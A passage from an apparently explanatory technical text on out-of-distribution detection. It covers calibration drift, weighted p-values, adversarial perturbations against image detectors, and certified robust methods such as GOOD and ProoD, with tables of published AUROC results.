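A guarantee based on old calibration data also fails if ID inputs gradually change. Suppose the anomaly scores are normally distributed and a new camera raises all of them by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate then gives a rate of 12.6%. Monitoring batches of inputs can reveal the drift, but the detector still needs recalibrating. If the recent inputs used to recalibrate it include undetected OOD inputs, they raise the threshold and make later OOD inputs harder to catch.

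If the change is a covariate shift, the analyst can instead weight each calibration score by the frequency of similar inputs in the new data divided by their frequency in the calibration data. For example, if the share of older patients rises from 10% to 50%, each older patient in the calibration data gets a weight of 5 and each younger one gets 5/9. In the formula for the p-value, the weights replace the counts, and the new patient's own weight replaces the 1.

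This restores the false-alarm guarantee if the weights are correct, but it can make anomalies harder to detect. With 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value for an older patient rises from 0.001 to about 0.005. Hennhöfer and Preisach also note that the usual proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not apply to weighted p-values, so limiting false discoveries requires a modified procedure.

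### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary can choose OOD inputs that look normal to the detector. This doesn't necessarily affect the false-alarm guarantee, which covers only ID inputs. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the average false-alarm rate stayed between 4.5% and 5.8% as the researchers made outliers more similar to ID data, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. The outliers most similar to ID data may have been impossible to detect without many more false alarms.

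Much smaller changes can also defeat common detectors. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested detectors on OOD images with small deliberate changes, with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The table gives the average AUROC over six OOD sets.

| Largest change per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Softmax baseline | fDBD | fDBD with ROSS |
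|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.578 | 0.695 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.251 | 0.435 | 0.746 |
| 8 | 0.038 | 0.179 | 0.588 |

An AUROC of 0.038 means that the detector almost always scores an altered OOD image as more normal than a real ID image. Adversaries can also alter ID images to cause false alarms, which could overwhelm the people who review them. When the ID images were altered instead, by up to 8 per pixel, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.279.

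ROSS, a method by Stoica and colleagues, makes detectors more robust by scoring 25 copies of an image, each with different random noise added. It takes the median of the scores and measures how much they vary, since scores tend to be less stable for OOD images. Some OOD images have stable scores too, so ROSS uses the variation only if the median suggests that the image is ID.

ROSS helps substantially, but at the largest change its AUROC is still not far above chance. The changes in these tests targeted the original scores, so changes designed against ROSS might weaken it further. ROSS also runs the classifier 25 times per image.

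### Certified detectors

Testing a detector against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Certified detectors instead have a proven upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every image in a neighbourhood, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most 0.01 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) computes this limit by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.49 and 0.51 and b is between 0.29 and 0.31, its output must be between 0.67 and 0.73. Repeating the calculation for every layer gives limits on the logits, and hence on the confidence.

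GOOD trains a classifier to keep the guaranteed upper limit on its confidence low around example OOD images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a GOOD classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was guaranteed to have confidence below 22.7% on every version of the photograph within a set range of small changes. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%. An Outlier Exposure classifier had low confidence on the original photograph but became overconfident after a small change to it.

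The intervals tend to widen with each layer. In the example, input intervals 0.02 wide produce an output interval 0.06 wide. In deep networks the limits become too loose to be useful, so GOOD uses fairly shallow networks, which classify less accurately.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of this loss by adding a small certified network to an ordinary deep classifier. The small network estimates the probability that an image is ID. The lower this probability, the closer the combined model's output is to an even split between the K classes. If the small network guarantees a probability of at most u throughout a neighbourhood, the combined confidence there is at most

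u + (1 − u)/K

With ten classes and u = 0.2, the limit is 28%, however confident the deep classifier is. The method is called ProoD.

The table compares detectors trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC is calculated from the proven upper limit on each OOD image's confidence.

| Method | Classification accuracy | AUROC, unchanged images | AUROC, strongest attack tested | Guaranteed AUROC |
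|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and detects unchanged OOD images well. The true worst case lies between the values in the last two columns. These are nearly equal for ProoD, so its worst case is known almost exactly. However, its guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 is barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the guaranteed AUROC for house numbers was only 0.197. ProoD did better when trained on larger photographs of animals, with guaranteed AUROCs of 0.575 for flowers, 0.657 for cars and 0.674 for aircraft.

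A certificate also does not guarantee that a detector will recognise every OOD image. It gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence around each image, but that limit may be high for an unfamiliar kind of image. ProoD needs suitable OOD examples for training, and its guarantee covers small changes to pixels, not changes such as a new viewing angle. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful guarantee for FPR95 under attack.

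Detectors trained on deliberately altered images can be more robust in practice than certified methods, though they offer no guarantee. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) found that certified methods were not competitive with them when pixel values could change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, about three times the change in the table above.

Another approach, randomized smoothing, bases its certificate on the classifier's outputs for many noisy copies of an image. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses it to certify standard OOD detectors, after a diffusion model has removed the noise from the copies. The certificate has a small probability of being wrong. Smoothing also requires thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, according to *LipNeXt* (2026). At 5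 milliseconds per pass, 10,000 passes would take 50 seconds, which is far too long for a self-driving car.
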